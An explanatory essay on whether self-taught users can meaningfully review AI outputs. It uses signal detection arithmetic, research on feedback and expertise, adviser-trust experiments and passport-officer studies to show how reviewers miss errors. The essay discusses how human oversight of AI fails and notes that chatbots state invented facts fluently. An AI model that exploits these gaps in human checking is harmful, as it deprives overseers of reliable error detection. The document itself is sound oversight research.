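# Can informally self-taught users provide meaningful human oversight of AI outputs?

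## What the question asks and how oversight can be measured

Human oversight of AI means that a person supervises an AI system and steps in when it goes wrong. For example, an insurance clerk might start using a chatbot to summarise long claim files without taking a course. The clerk tries some prompts, keeps the ones that give readable results, and after a few months produces most summaries this way. The company requires a person to read and approve each summary before a manager decides the claim, and that person is the clerk. The clerk's approval is the last check for errors, such as a missing policy exclusion or a wrong date, before the company pays or refuses the claim.

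The arrangement protects the claimant only if the clerk can tell a bad summary from a good one. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that adding a person to an automated decision does not by itself improve outcomes. Many workers learned to use AI tools much as this clerk did, and it is unclear whether they can do the checking their approval implies.

### Who the self-taught user is

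An informally self-taught user is someone who learned an AI tool by using it, without instruction or systematic correction. A manager occasionally sent a summary back to the clerk, but the clerk never had structured feedback, meaning prompt, reliable information on whether each judgment was right, including those the clerk had no reason to doubt.

People who are self-taught in this sense can differ widely in what they know about the tool and about the subject of its output. Tool knowledge is knowing how an AI tool behaves and where it tends to fail, such as that a chatbot can state an invented fact as fluently as a true one. Subject knowledge is knowing the field that the output is about. A doctor who picked up a chatbot at home may know little about the tool but a lot about the drug doses in its answers. A tenant who asks it about notice periods may know little about either, and a software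 engineer who understands language models well may know no more about housing law than the tenant. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) list training for the oversight role and expertise in the subject as separate influences on how well someone oversees a system in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*.

Knowledge of either kind is more useful when the person also has a way to check. For the clerk, that means having the claim file and the time to open it. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* in which people with a background in psychology or computer science reviewed an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants got a printed sample solution and 82 answers to check in 20 minutes, a little under 15 seconds per answer. They knew the subject but barely had time to use the solution. Many tried to check every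 test anyway, which they found ineffective and frustrating.

The claim file also supplies the ground truth, a correct answer established independently of the user and the tool. Many outputs have no ground truth this clear. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) describes a hypothetical system that picks candidates for job interviews. Its provider sets its own minimum selection rates for minority groups as the standard of fairness, and it is uncertain whether that standard binds the reviewer at the company using the system. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that earlier research mostly kept to fields with clear criteria, such as medicine and programming. Findings about catching errors therefore apply better to a dosage or a piece of code than to career advice.

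AI literacy and the quality of finished work are easy but poor substitutes for measuring a reviewer's skill. Researchers usually measure AI literacy, a broad term for knowing how AI works and how to use and appraise it, by asking people to rate themselves. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, cite a review that found 16 AI literacy scales, of which three tested performance. They add that knowing that chatbots make things up is different from catching a fabrication in one's own work under time pressure. They are developing a commercial test of that skill, so they have an interest in the point, though the count of scales comes from someone else's review. As for the quality of the work, Koch (2026) observes in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* that two people can produce identical AI-assisted work and differ greatly in their ability to find its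 errors.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Meaningful oversight is review by a person who can detect a bad output, has the authority to change or stop it, and does so often enough to matter. Sterz and colleagues, who treat "meaningful" and "effective" as synonyms, start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk and derive four conditions a person must meet to reduce it.

The person needs causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants, the ability to disregard the ranking may be enough. A stop button that does not work gives no causal power, regardless of the job description. The person also needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to see that a risk is present and which action would reduce it. The third requirement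 is self-control, the ability to decide on an action and carry it through. Severe lack of sleep can prevent this, as can a monitoring job so dull that attention drifts. Finally, the person needs fitting intentions. A racist reviewer of university applications could have all the required power and knowledge and use them to make the outcome worse.

All four conditions have to hold, each to a degree that depends on the setting. The clerk has causal power because they can refuse to approve a summary. Their intentions are less certain, because they adopted the chatbot to save time and now have to judge its work. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict of roles for a hiring manager who uses an AI system and must also monitor it for unfairness. Being self-taught mainly affects epistemic access, and most of the evidence on self-taught users concerns that condition.

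*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight more strictly, as a deliberate activity for which an organisation designates and trains people. That definition excludes the clerk, so it would answer the question without any evidence. The conditions of Sterz and colleagues are more useful here because they leave it to evidence whether an untrained person can meet them. The newer framework does help by dividing epistemic access into three parts. The relevant information has to be available, and the reviewer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. If a summary omits a policy exclusion, the clerk needs to have the file at hand, notice the omission, and understand that it changes the claim.

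### Hits, false alarms and the base rate

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analyzing error detection with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgments on uncertain evidence. This requires measuring the reviewer's hit rate, which is the share of wrong outputs they flag, and their false alarm rate, which is the share of correct outputs they flag as wrong. To work out what a review achieves, one also needs the base rate of errors, which is the share of all outputs that are wrong before review.

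Suppose the chatbot produces 100 summaries and 10 are wrong. The clerk flags 6 of the 10 wrong ones (a 60% hit rate) and 9 of the 90 correct ones (a 10% false alarm rate). The clerk accepts the other 85 summaries, of which 4 are wrong, so the error rate among accepted summaries is 4.7%, compared with 10% without review. Someone who flagged 15 summaries at random would catch one or two of the errors on average, and the error rate among the accepted ones would stay at about 10%.

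Overall accuracy is a poor measure of oversight. The clerk judged 87 of the 100 summaries correctly (6 hits and 81 correct acceptances). A colleague who approved every summary unread would have judged 90 correctly but caught none of the faulty ones.

The same reviewer also gets different results with different tools. The table below shows results for 1,000 outputs, with the hit rate fixed at 60%, the false alarm rate fixed at 10%, and only the base rate varying.

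| Base rate of errors | Wrong outputs flagged | Correct outputs flagged | Wrong outputs among those accepted | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 8 of 890 | 0.9% |
| 10% | 60 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 40 of 850 | 4.7% |
| 30% | 180 of 300 | 70 of 700 | 120 of 750 | 16% |

Only about one flag in nine identifies a real error when the tool is very reliable, while most flags are justified when the tool is poor. Yet the outputs accepted from the poor tool are still worse than the reliable tool's unreviewed outputs.

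Signal detection theory also separates how well a reviewer can tell wrong outputs from correct ones, called sensitivity, from how much suspicion the reviewer needs before flagging something. The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. For the clerk, this gives 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.53. Random flagging gives zero. Suppose that after an embarrassing mistake the clerk starts flagging on lighter suspicion, and the false alarm rate rises to 30%. If sensitivity has not changed, the hit rate rises to about 84%. The clerk catches more errors but also sends back 27 correct summaries instead of 9, and is no better at telling wrong summaries from correct ones.

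For this reason, Peh and colleagues warn that a test that scores only hits rewards suspicion. How suspicious a reviewer should be depends on the base rate of errors and on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If correct outputs outnumber wrong ones nine to one, a reviewer should want fairly strong evidence before flagging an output, unless a missed error does far more harm than a false alarm. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that the design of an AI aid can change how much evidence people demand while their accuracy looks unchanged, and that domain expertise did not prevent this.

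### Why calibration is not enough

In some studies, people rate how sure they are instead of flagging errors. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy over many judgments. If a clerk is 90% sure of each of 100 summaries and 90 of them are right, the clerk is perfectly calibrated but still can't tell which ten are wrong.

Finding those ten requires discrimination, the ability to be more confident about right outputs than about wrong ones. Psychologists have long distinguished this ability from overall confidence. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, stress that a person can be highly confident overall without being more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, illustrates the distinction with two imaginary language models. One reports 90% confidence every time and is right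 90% of the time. The other is right 80% of the time, and reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Its average confidence is 88%, so it is overconfident, but its users would know which answers to recheck.

A common measure of discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (Steyvers and Peters, 2025, *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*). Guessing gives 50%. The well-calibrated clerk, whose confidence never varies, scores no better and would have to choose at random which summaries to check more closely. Someone can learn from experience that a chatbot is right about nine times in ten and still be unable to tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

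### Over-reliance and automation bias

Over-reliance is accepting an AI output that is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues treat it as a behavior, unlike trust, which is an attitude. A programmer who adopts AI-written code with a security hole has over-relied on the tool, regardless of how much they trusted it. The clerk also over-relied on AI by approving the four wrong summaries. The opposite failure, rejecting correct output, is under-reliance.

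Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's suggestion more weight than the evidence warrants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how, in fields such as aviation, people overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag and act on its incorrect advice. Automation bias is one of several possible causes of over-reliance. A clerk who reads every line sceptically will still approve a summary with a missing exclusion if they don't know that such exclusions exist. If told to trust the chatbot less, that clerk would flag more summaries, many of them correct, and might never find the missing exclusion.

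### What would count as a yes

Self-taught users provide meaningful oversight if they flag a useful share of the wrong outputs, if the false alarm rate and the time spent are acceptable for the setting, and if the result is better than no review. What is acceptable depends on the stakes. Suppose the clerk spends two minutes reading each summary and ten minutes resolving each false alarm. Reviewing 100 summaries with nine false alarms then takes 290 minutes and catches six errors, or about 48 minutes per error caught. That is a reasonable amount of time to catch an error that would have wrongly refused a claim, but a lot for an error in the notes of a routine meeting.

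Raising the hit rate can do more harm than good. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), showing AI reviewers a detailed record of how the work was done cut missed errors from 1.4% to zero but raised false alarms from 39% to 60%. In 1,000 items, half of them flawed, that means 7 fewer missed errors and 105 more false alarms. The change is worthwhile only if a missed error does at least about fifteen times as much harm as a false alarm. The same arithmetic applies to human reviewers.

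A reviewer passes the comparison with no review if fewer errors get through than if the tool's output had gone out untouched. This is harder than it looks, because reviewers can add mistakes of their own. If the clerk rewrote all 15 flagged summaries instead of sending them for a second look, fixing the six bad ones but spoiling the nine good ones, 13 of the 100 summaries would end up wrong instead of 10. Showing that people do better with an AI tool than without it is not enough, because they may still do worse than the tool alone. Peh and colleagues cite a review of many experiments in which people working with AI beat people working alone on average, but often did worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone. The doctor may pass the test where the tenant fails, and either may pass only when there is a source to check against.

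## Why practice without feedback may not teach people to spot errors

After a year of approving summaries, the clerk will have judged thousands of them. Psychologists who study expertise have found that whether this kind of practice improves judgment depends on what people find out after each decision. Practice can build skill when people learn quickly and reliably whether they were right. Without that feedback, they may become faster and more confident while remaining about as accurate as before.

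### When experience produces skill

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation calls up something the person has learned from earlier cases. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgments are often wrong, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose intuitions were often right. The two psychologists expected to disagree when they compared their views, but found that they mostly agreed.

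They conclude that this skill requires two conditions. First, the environment must contain valid cues, which are signs reliably related to whatever the person is judging. A burning building probably shows such signs before it collapses, even if no firefighter can list them. Public information is unlikely to contain valid cues to a share's future price, because the price would already reflect them. Second, people need enough opportunity to learn the cues through prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback.

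Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could recognise infants with life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. Researchers who asked them about particular cases found a range of cues, some new to the medical literature. Sick infants show signs, and nurses would soon learn from the test results whether their suspicions were right.

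Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, contrast weather forecasters with clinical psychologists. When forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained about 90% of the time. Forecasters can use pressure readings and wind patterns, and they find out within a day whether they were right. A clinical psychologist may never learn for certain whether a diagnosis was correct, and experienced clinicians do only slightly better than novices.

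People can also be good at some parts of a job and less good at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and consider it the norm. Auditors may be good at judging accounts receivable but much worse at recognising signs of fraud. Success at one task can make people overconfident about another. A financial analyst who judges a firm's commercial prospects well may feel just as sure when judging whether its shares are underpriced.

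Confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgment is right because, as Kahneman and Klein point out, sound and unsound intuitions feel the same. Confidence often depends on how well the available information fits together, regardless of its quality. This could be a particular problem with chatbots, which can produce fluent and consistent text whether or not it is true.

The two conditions apply to judgments that people make by recognition. A clerk who compares a summary with the claim file line by line doesn't need practice at spotting errors, because the file shows them. But few people check everything. If the clerk has time to open only 15 of 100 files, they will probably choose the ones whose summaries look wrong to them, and practice without feedback is unlikely to make them better at choosing.

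### Which AI tasks give useful feedback

In 2001 the psychologist Robin Hogarth introduced the terms "kind" and "wicked" for learning environments. In a kind environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful, and people can connect it to the judgment that led to it. In a wicked one, feedback is poor, misleading or missing. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of an early twentieth-century New York physician who was famous for diagnosing typhoid in its early stages. The physician felt each patient's tongue before making the prediction, and the predictions always came true because the physician's hands were spreading the disease.

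Hogarth and colleagues define the distinction more precisely by comparing the setting in which people learn with the setting in which they apply what they learned. The environment is kind if the information in the two settings matches, apart from random error, and wicked if it differs systematically. It can differ systematically when some cases are missing from people's experience. For example, a personnel manager who hires only applicants with high test scores never sees how the others would have performed. A person who reviews AI outputs has a similar gap, because the errors they miss never become part of their experience of what errors look like.

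The table below applies the distinction to some common uses of AI. It is based on reasoning about how each task usually goes, not on measurements.

| Task | What the user is likely to find out | Errors likely to stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a short program | An error message within seconds if the code does not run | Security holes, wrong results for unusual inputs |
| Planning a train journey | On the day of travel, whether the train exists | A faster or cheaper route |
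| Summarising a claim file | A complaint months later, in a few cases | Missing exclusions, wrong dates that nobody disputes |
| Answering a legal or historical question | Usually nothing, unless someone looks up the answer | Invented court cases, false attributions |

Programming is a fairly kind environment for learning to spot errors that stop the program, because the crash shows that something is wrong. Someone who has fixed hundreds of crashes in AI-written code may have learned to predict them but still have learned nothing about security holes, which leave the program running normally. This would be fractionated expertise, meaning skill at some tasks in a field but not others, and success with crashes could make the programmer too confident about spotting other errors.

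Legal and historical claims may lack valid cues as well as feedback. An invented court case has party names, a year and a page reference, just like a real one. If nothing in the text shows that the case is invented, feedback cannot teach people to recognise it by reading. Feedback could still teach them to look up every case, which is useful but is a different skill from spotting errors in the text.

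The tool may also change. Hogarth and colleagues describe a manager who doesn't realise that the pool of applicants has changed, so that past experience no longer fits. An update to a chatbot could have the same effect. A user who learned to expect arithmetic slips might keep checking sums after the update fixed most of them, and overlook a new kind of error.

### How unnoticed errors make a tool look better

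In *Confidence in judgment* (1978), Einhorn and Hogarth set out to explain why people have great confidence in judgments that research had shown to be poor. Their later review, *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981), explains that when people act on their judgments, the action often determines which outcomes they see. For example, a personnel manager who hires by test scores sees only how the people hired perform.

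The outcomes that people do see can be good for reasons unrelated to their judgment. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants would do a job well and an employer picks 20 at random. About 16 of the 20 will do well, and the employer will seem to be good at choosing people. Einhorn and Hogarth formally modeled this process and found that, under a wide range of conditions, people could learn to be overconfident in poor judgment and remain so.

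AI outputs can mislead people in much the same way. Suppose someone asks a chatbot 200 questions and gets 20 wrong answers, but notices only five of them. The other 15 look fine, so the person counts them as correct, and the chatbot appears to be right 195 times out of 200, or 97.5% of the time, when its real accuracy is 90%.

If the user never mistakes a correct answer for a wrong one, the error rate they see is the real error rate multiplied by the share of errors they catch. Here that is 10% × 25%, or 2.5%. The user sees only the 2.5%, which could equally come from a tool that is wrong only 2.5% of the time and a reviewer who catches every error. Asking more questions does not help. After 2,000 questions, the user will have noticed about 50 of 200 errors, and the tool will still seem 97.5% accurate. Hogarth and colleagues make the general point that larger samples might not help when experience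 is systematically incomplete.

People who miss more errors will also think the tool is more accurate. Someone who notices 16 of the 20 errors will think it is 92% accurate, while someone who notices none will think it is perfect. If people check a tool less when they trust it more, those who miss the most errors will also check the least.

People probably notice obvious errors, such as an impossible date or a garbled name, more often than typical ones. A user who learns to look for obvious errors may conclude that an answer without them is safe.

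Flagging an output often produces feedback, while approving it usually does not. When the clerk sends back a summary, someone compares it with the file and tells the clerk whether the flag was justified. If the clerk flags 15 of 100 summaries and nine of those 15 are correct, the clerk will learn about all nine false alarms. But if four of the 85 approved summaries were wrong, the clerk will probably never hear about them. This feedback gives the clerk a reason to flag less, which would let more errors through.

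People can also create the evidence for their own beliefs. Einhorn and Hogarth imagine a waiter who gives better service to customers who seem likely to tip well. These customers do tip well, perhaps because of the service, so the waiter's prediction seems correct. Similarly, a user who trusts a chatbot on history but not on medicine may check only the medical answers. All the errors they find will then be medical, which seems to confirm that the history answers are reliable.

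The waiter could test the prediction by giving poor service to some of the promising customers, at the risk of losing tips. An AI user can run a safer test by fully checking a random sample of answers, including ones that look fine. If 20 of 200 answers are wrong, a random sample of 20 will contain two errors on average, and at least one about 89% of the time. But this takes time and requires a source to check against, and someone who has noticed only five errors in 200 answers has little reason to do it.

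### What people can learn without feedback

Even without feedback, users often have their own opinion and can see whether the tool agrees. If they are usually right, a tool that often disagrees with them is probably often wrong. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2019) studied whether people can learn about advisers this way.

Suppose each question has two possible answers. The user is right with probability *a* and the adviser with probability *b*, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

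agreement = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

A user who is right 70% of the time will agree with a 90% accurate adviser on 66% of questions (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) and with a 60% accurate adviser on 54%. The user agrees more often with the better adviser, but the difference in agreement is only 12 points, while the difference in accuracy is 30. A user who is only guessing agrees with both advisers 50% of the time and cannot tell them apart.

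In general, the gap in agreement is the gap in accuracy multiplied by (2*a* − 1). The table below shows how quickly the agreement gap shrinks as the user knows less. The last column gives roughly how many questions each adviser must answer before the agreement gap is twice its standard error, a common rule of thumb for telling a real difference from chance.

| User's accuracy | Agreement with 90% accurate adviser | Agreement with 60% accurate adviser | Gap in points | Questions needed per adviser |
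|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 60% | 30 | 15 |
| 90% | 82% | 58% | 24 | 27 |
| 70% | 66% | 54% | 12 | 130 |
| 60% | 58% | 52% | 6 | 550 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

Without feedback, a user who is always right learns which adviser is better as fast as someone who gets feedback on every answer. A user who is right 60% of the time needs more than 35 times as many questions, and one who is right less than half the time would come to prefer the worse adviser.

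The user's accuracy in this formula measures their subject knowledge, so people can gain tool knowledge from unaided practice only to the extent that they already know the subject. A doctor who asks a chatbot about familiar drugs will gradually learn how far to trust it on doses. A tenant who knows nothing about notice periods can ask about them for years without learning how often the answers are wrong.

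Most questions people ask a chatbot have more than two possible answers, so two wrong answers are less likely to match by chance. That makes agreement somewhat better evidence that both answers are right. But the tenant has no answer of their own to compare, and people often ask a chatbot because they don't know the answer.

People can judge advisers better than by just counting agreements if they give more weight to questions they feel sure about. For example, a user might be 90% accurate on half of the questions and guess on the rest, which makes 70% overall. On the questions they know, they agree with one adviser 82% of the time and the other 58%. On the guesses, they agree with both equally often. If the user can tell which answers are guesses and ignore them, they need about 54 questions per adviser instead of about 130. This depends on discrimination, because a user who feels equally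 sure about everything can't tell which answers to ignore.

Pescetelli and Yeung's first experiment had 46 participants. A computer flashed two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds, and participants indicated which box had more dots and how sure they were. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that participants would be right about 71% of the time. One of four virtual advisers, each with a photograph and a recorded voice, then gave an opinion, and participants could revise their answer. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two were right 60% of the time. In each pair, one adviser was always right when she sounded sure, while the other's confidence was unrelated to whether she was right. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, while the other half received only their overall score after each block of trials.

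Over 500 trials, participants with and without feedback gave more weight to the more accurate advisers and to those whose confidence indicated whether they were right. The researchers found no reliable difference between the two groups. Without feedback, the effect was clear in how far participants moved their answers after hearing advice, but weaker in their ratings of the advisers, where the effect of accuracy narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). With 23 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit of feedback, so it is better evidence that people can learn something without feedback than that feedback makes no difference.

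The conditions were also favorable. Participants had to answer before they heard the advice, they scored well above chance, and the advisers' errors were independent of the participants' errors. People who use chatbots often lack one or more of these advantages.

### When the user and the tool make the same mistakes

Agreement is misleading when people share their adviser's mistakes. In a second experiment with 46 people, Pescetelli and Yeung separately varied how often advisers were right and how often they agreed with the participant. One adviser was right 60% of the time but agreed 80% of the time, because she tended to repeat the participant's errors. Another was right 80% of the time but agreed 60% of the time.

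Without feedback, participants gave higher trust ratings to advisers who agreed with them more. The advisers' accuracy had no detectable effect on these ratings and a small effect on how far participants moved their answers. With feedback, accuracy affected both measures more than agreement did, although participants still gave advisers some credit for agreeing with them.

A third experiment used three advisers who were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often overall, but in different situations. Without feedback, participants most trusted the adviser who tended to agree when they were right and felt sure, though her lead over one of the other two could have been chance. With feedback, they trusted her least and gave their highest ratings to an adviser who tended to agree when they were right but unsure. That adviser was more useful because people gain more from support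 when they are in doubt. Giving more weight to agreement when one feels sure helps if errors are independent, but here it favored the least informative adviser.

Pescetelli and Yeung also simulated networks of agents that learned whom to trust. When feedback was rare and the evidence was weak, agents came to place more trust in those who shared their initial bias. This preference faded as feedback became more common.

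These results suggest a problem for people who check the same tool that taught them a subject, though this is an inference because the experiments used dots and virtual advisers, and nobody learned the task from the advisers. Suppose a tenant learned housing law from a chatbot. The tenant may have learned the chatbot's mistakes, and would then see nothing odd when it repeats them. If the tenant and the chatbot are both right 70% of the time and make exactly the same mistakes, they will agree on every question. The chatbot will then look better to the tenant than an independent adviser who is right 90% of the time, because the tenant would agree with that adviser on only 66% of two-option questions. The tenant and the chatbot would usually share fewer mistakes than this, because people also learn from other sources and chatbots do not always repeat an answer.

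Reading order may create a similar problem. If the clerk reads the summary before the claim file, the summary may influence what they notice in the file, which would make their agreement with the summary weaker evidence that it is right.

### Why users may not look for feedback

Even where feedback is available, people may not take the time to get it. John Carroll and Mary Beth Rosson's *Paradox of the Active User* (1987) describes how people who want to get their work done start using a new computer system without first learning how it works, even when learning would save them time later. Once they have a method that is good enough, they tend to keep it and stop learning. They also rely on what they already know, as when people new to word processors treated them like typewriters.

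Carroll and Rosson were mainly concerned with how efficiently people work. Someone using a slow method might at least notice the wasted time, but a poor way of checking AI outputs may seem to have no drawback. If a clerk checks summaries by skimming each one for odd dates, the method appears to work because the clerk rarely finds out about the errors it misses.

Larrick and Feiler give the similar example of a driver who always takes the usual way home and never learns how long the other routes take. They also cite research in which people without feedback greatly overestimated their own performance, but became more realistic when they expected immediate and accurate feedback. A clerk who knows that a supervisor will check some approved summaries tomorrow may therefore judge their own reviewing more realistically, even before seeing the results.

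People can also learn from other people's experience. Larrick and Feiler point out that societies learned which mushrooms were poisonous from the people who ate them, and passed the knowledge on. Similarly, a self-taught user can learn from a news story that chatbots invent court cases, without ever having caught one. This is tool knowledge, and it may lead them to look cases up. But Larrick and Feiler argue that people learn best if they can then practise using such knowledge with quick feedback, as medical students do on ward rounds with an experienced doctor. Self-taught users usually lack that kind of practice.

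Feedback does not guarantee learning either. As a psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt he could predict how well each would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt as strongly as before that he understood each candidate.

### Predictions about self-taught users

If this account is right, long use of a tool should make people faster and more confident but do little to help them catch errors that have no visible consequences. The account would be weakened if experienced users without structured feedback caught many more of these errors than newcomers with the same subject knowledge. Some older kinds of work also provide little feedback. Passport officers rarely hear about the impostors they let through, and spreadsheet users can go for years without discovering a wrong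 formula.

Subject knowledge should matter more than time spent with the tool. A doctor who is new to chatbots should catch more wrong drug doses than a layperson who has used one every day for two years. The same person should also be better at catching kinds of error that usually become obvious, such as code that crashes, than other kinds.

People are likely to overestimate the accuracy of the tools they use, and those who catch the fewest errors are likely to overestimate it most. People who learned the subject from the tool will probably trust it more than equally knowledgeable people who learned it elsewhere, but they will probably be no better at finding its mistakes.

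Experiments that compare how people judge AI advice with and without feedback test the central claim most directly. If the outputs contain valid cues, feedback on every judgment, including the outputs that people accepted, should help them tell wrong outputs from correct ones. If feedback changes only how often people flag outputs, they have learned something about how common errors are but not how to recognise one.

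## What older studies of beginners and professional checkers found

Long before chatbots, psychologists studied how beginners judge their own skill and how well professionals catch impostors or wrong formulas. Some of these studies tested the prediction that people who practise without feedback become faster and more confident but no more accurate. The tasks mostly involved faces, formulas and invented diseases, so how far each finding applies to AI output depends on how closely the task resembles checking that output.

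### How beginners become overconfident

*Overconfidence among beginners* (Sanchez and Dunning, 2018) reports six studies of how confidence develops. In four, participants learned to make judgments from several imperfect clues. For example, they diagnosed "zombie diseases" from a patient's symptoms. Participants found out after every case whether they were right (Ballantyne and Dunning, 2022, *Skeptics say, 'Do your own research.' It's not that simple*).

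According to Duke, in *Bad News in the Event of a Zombie Apocalypse*, the beginners were right about 55% of the time at first and estimated their accuracy at 50%, so they did not start out overconfident. After a few more correct diagnoses, they estimated it at 73%, though it was still below 60%. Sanchez and Dunning call this surge a "beginner's bubble". Later cases exposed flaws in the beginners' thinking, and their confidence levelled off while their accuracy slowly improved. Then their confidence began to rise again.

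Sanchez and Dunning trace the bubble to theories that people form after a few cases. Ballantyne, Celniker and Dunning (2022), in *Do Your Own Research*, add that people tend to stop gathering evidence too early when the first results all point the same way. Luck can easily produce such results. Someone who is right 60% of the time has about a one in five chance of getting the first three cases right, and a chatbot that is right 90% of the time has a 35% chance of answering a new user's first ten questions correctly. Participants in the experiments soon ran into their own mistakes, but a chatbot user may not.

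These learners had feedback on every case, so a little feedback does not guarantee calibration. Medical Xpress (2018) describes a similar result from the University of Rochester. More than 500 adults learned by trial and error which coloured shapes counted as a "Daxxy", a made-up object. They saw 24 shapes and found out whether each guess was right, but their certainty followed their latest results rather than their overall record. In *Persistent Miscalibration for Low and High Achievers despite Practice Test Feedback*, biology students still misjudged their own performance after practice tests had shown them how they were doing.

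The other two studies by Sanchez and Dunning looked at financial literacy across age groups. People's ratings of their own knowledge rose sharply among young adults and then levelled off until late adulthood, while actual knowledge rose slowly and steadily. This pattern resembles the bubble, but 25-year-olds and 50-year-olds differ in many ways besides how much they have learned.

All six studies measured how people rate their own judgment or knowledge, and no participant had to find mistakes in someone else's work. The studies therefore suggest that a new AI user may soon feel competent, but they don't show how many errors that user would catch.

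Even a short lesson may have this effect. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* (2026) examined whether brief exposure to medical information makes people more confident than their diagnoses justify. The Learning Scientists state the result in the title of their summary, *"Blips" of Knowledge Reduce Accuracy and Increase Confidence*.

Longer courses can lead people to mistake what sounds familiar for what they know. In a talk published as *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (Patton and Dunning, 2026), the psychologist David Dunning described asking students in a psychology and law class about legal concepts that the researchers had invented. By the end of the semester, 83% claimed some knowledge of them, far more than in a comparison class. Such students might also think they recognize a legal doctrine that a chatbot invented.

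Dunning also described current research in which one group judges scientific statements and another judges their opposites. Without a bias either way, the two groups together would answer "true" half the time, but for most statements they do so well over half the time. People who know more science, however, are somewhat better at recognising true statements and much better at rejecting false ones. This fits the prediction that subject knowledge helps people catch errors, although Dunning gave no figures for the size of the advantage.

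### Passport officers and years of practice

Passport officers compare faces with photographs every day, but *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) notes that they rarely find out whether they were right. The researchers tested officers at the Sydney passport office, who had been in the job for more than eight years on average.

In the first test, 34 students acted as passport applicants, and thirty officers had ten seconds per student to decide whether the student matched a photo on a screen. The officers accepted 14% of the photos that showed someone else (a hit rate of 86%) and rejected 6% of the genuine ones (the false alarm rate). In some ways this was easier than the real job. The genuine photos were only days old, and the researchers had to choose the impostors from a small and varied group of students, whereas a real fraudster can look for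 a passport belonging to someone who looks like them.

The first test had no comparison group, so the researchers ran a second test two years later, in which 27 officers and 38 students judged 84 pairs of photographs. The officers took much longer but were not reliably more accurate overall, and they had a small advantage in only one of the four conditions. On a standard face-matching test, 30 officers scored 79%, compared with 81% for members of the public.

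Officers with more years in the job did no better on any of the three tests. Each test had 30 officers or fewer, so the researchers could have missed a modest benefit. But the correlations between experience and accuracy were all zero or slightly negative, so a large benefit is unlikely. Nearly all the officers had also taken a short course in comparing faces feature by feature. Some officers were right every time, while others scored below 70% on tests where guessing would give 50%.

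Findings on officers are mixed. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which German passport officers outperformed novices. However, officers who had served longer did worse, so initial training may explain the advantage better than experience does. The paper also mentions earlier findings that notaries and supermarket cashiers were no better than untrained people at matching faces.

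### Reviewing a computer's suggestions

Staff at the Australian passport office also reviewed results from face recognition software, a task closer to checking AI output. The software compared each new applicant's photo with a database of passport holders and displayed the most similar faces. An officer then decided whether any of them was the applicant, since a match under another name could indicate fraud. Officers made about 60 of these checks a day, or roughly 13,000 a year.

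White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested 24 of these officers, whom the office calls review staff. They also tested 48 untrained people and seven facial examiners, specialists who investigate suspected fraud. Each person had 18 seconds to judge each of 180 lists of eight faces. Half of the lists included a photo of the applicant from an earlier passport.

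The review staff were right on 48.1% of the lists, the untrained people on 47.6%, and the examiners on 69.1%. Daily use of the software had given the review staff no measurable advantage over the untrained people, and staff who had worked at the passport office longer did no better.

It is unclear why the examiners did better. They had more training than the review staff, spent more of each day comparing faces, and worked alongside other specialists, so they may have received more feedback and learned from discussing cases. Or they may have had more natural talent, since people who are good at the task may be more likely to stay in the role. There were also only seven examiners. The study shows that some people can do this job much better than others, but not that a particular kind of training would bring everyone up to the examiners' level.

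When the applicant was in the list, the examiners were about as likely as the other groups to say wrongly that nobody matched. They did better than those groups because they picked the wrong face less often.

The software made the task harder. In an earlier experiment, people who looked for a face among ten others made errors 30% of the time, compared with more than 50% in this study. Some of the difference probably came from the age of the photos. But White and colleagues point out that the software could search more than a million passport images for lookalikes, which made its wrong suggestions unusually convincing. Chatbots may pose a similar problem, because their wrong answers often sound correct.

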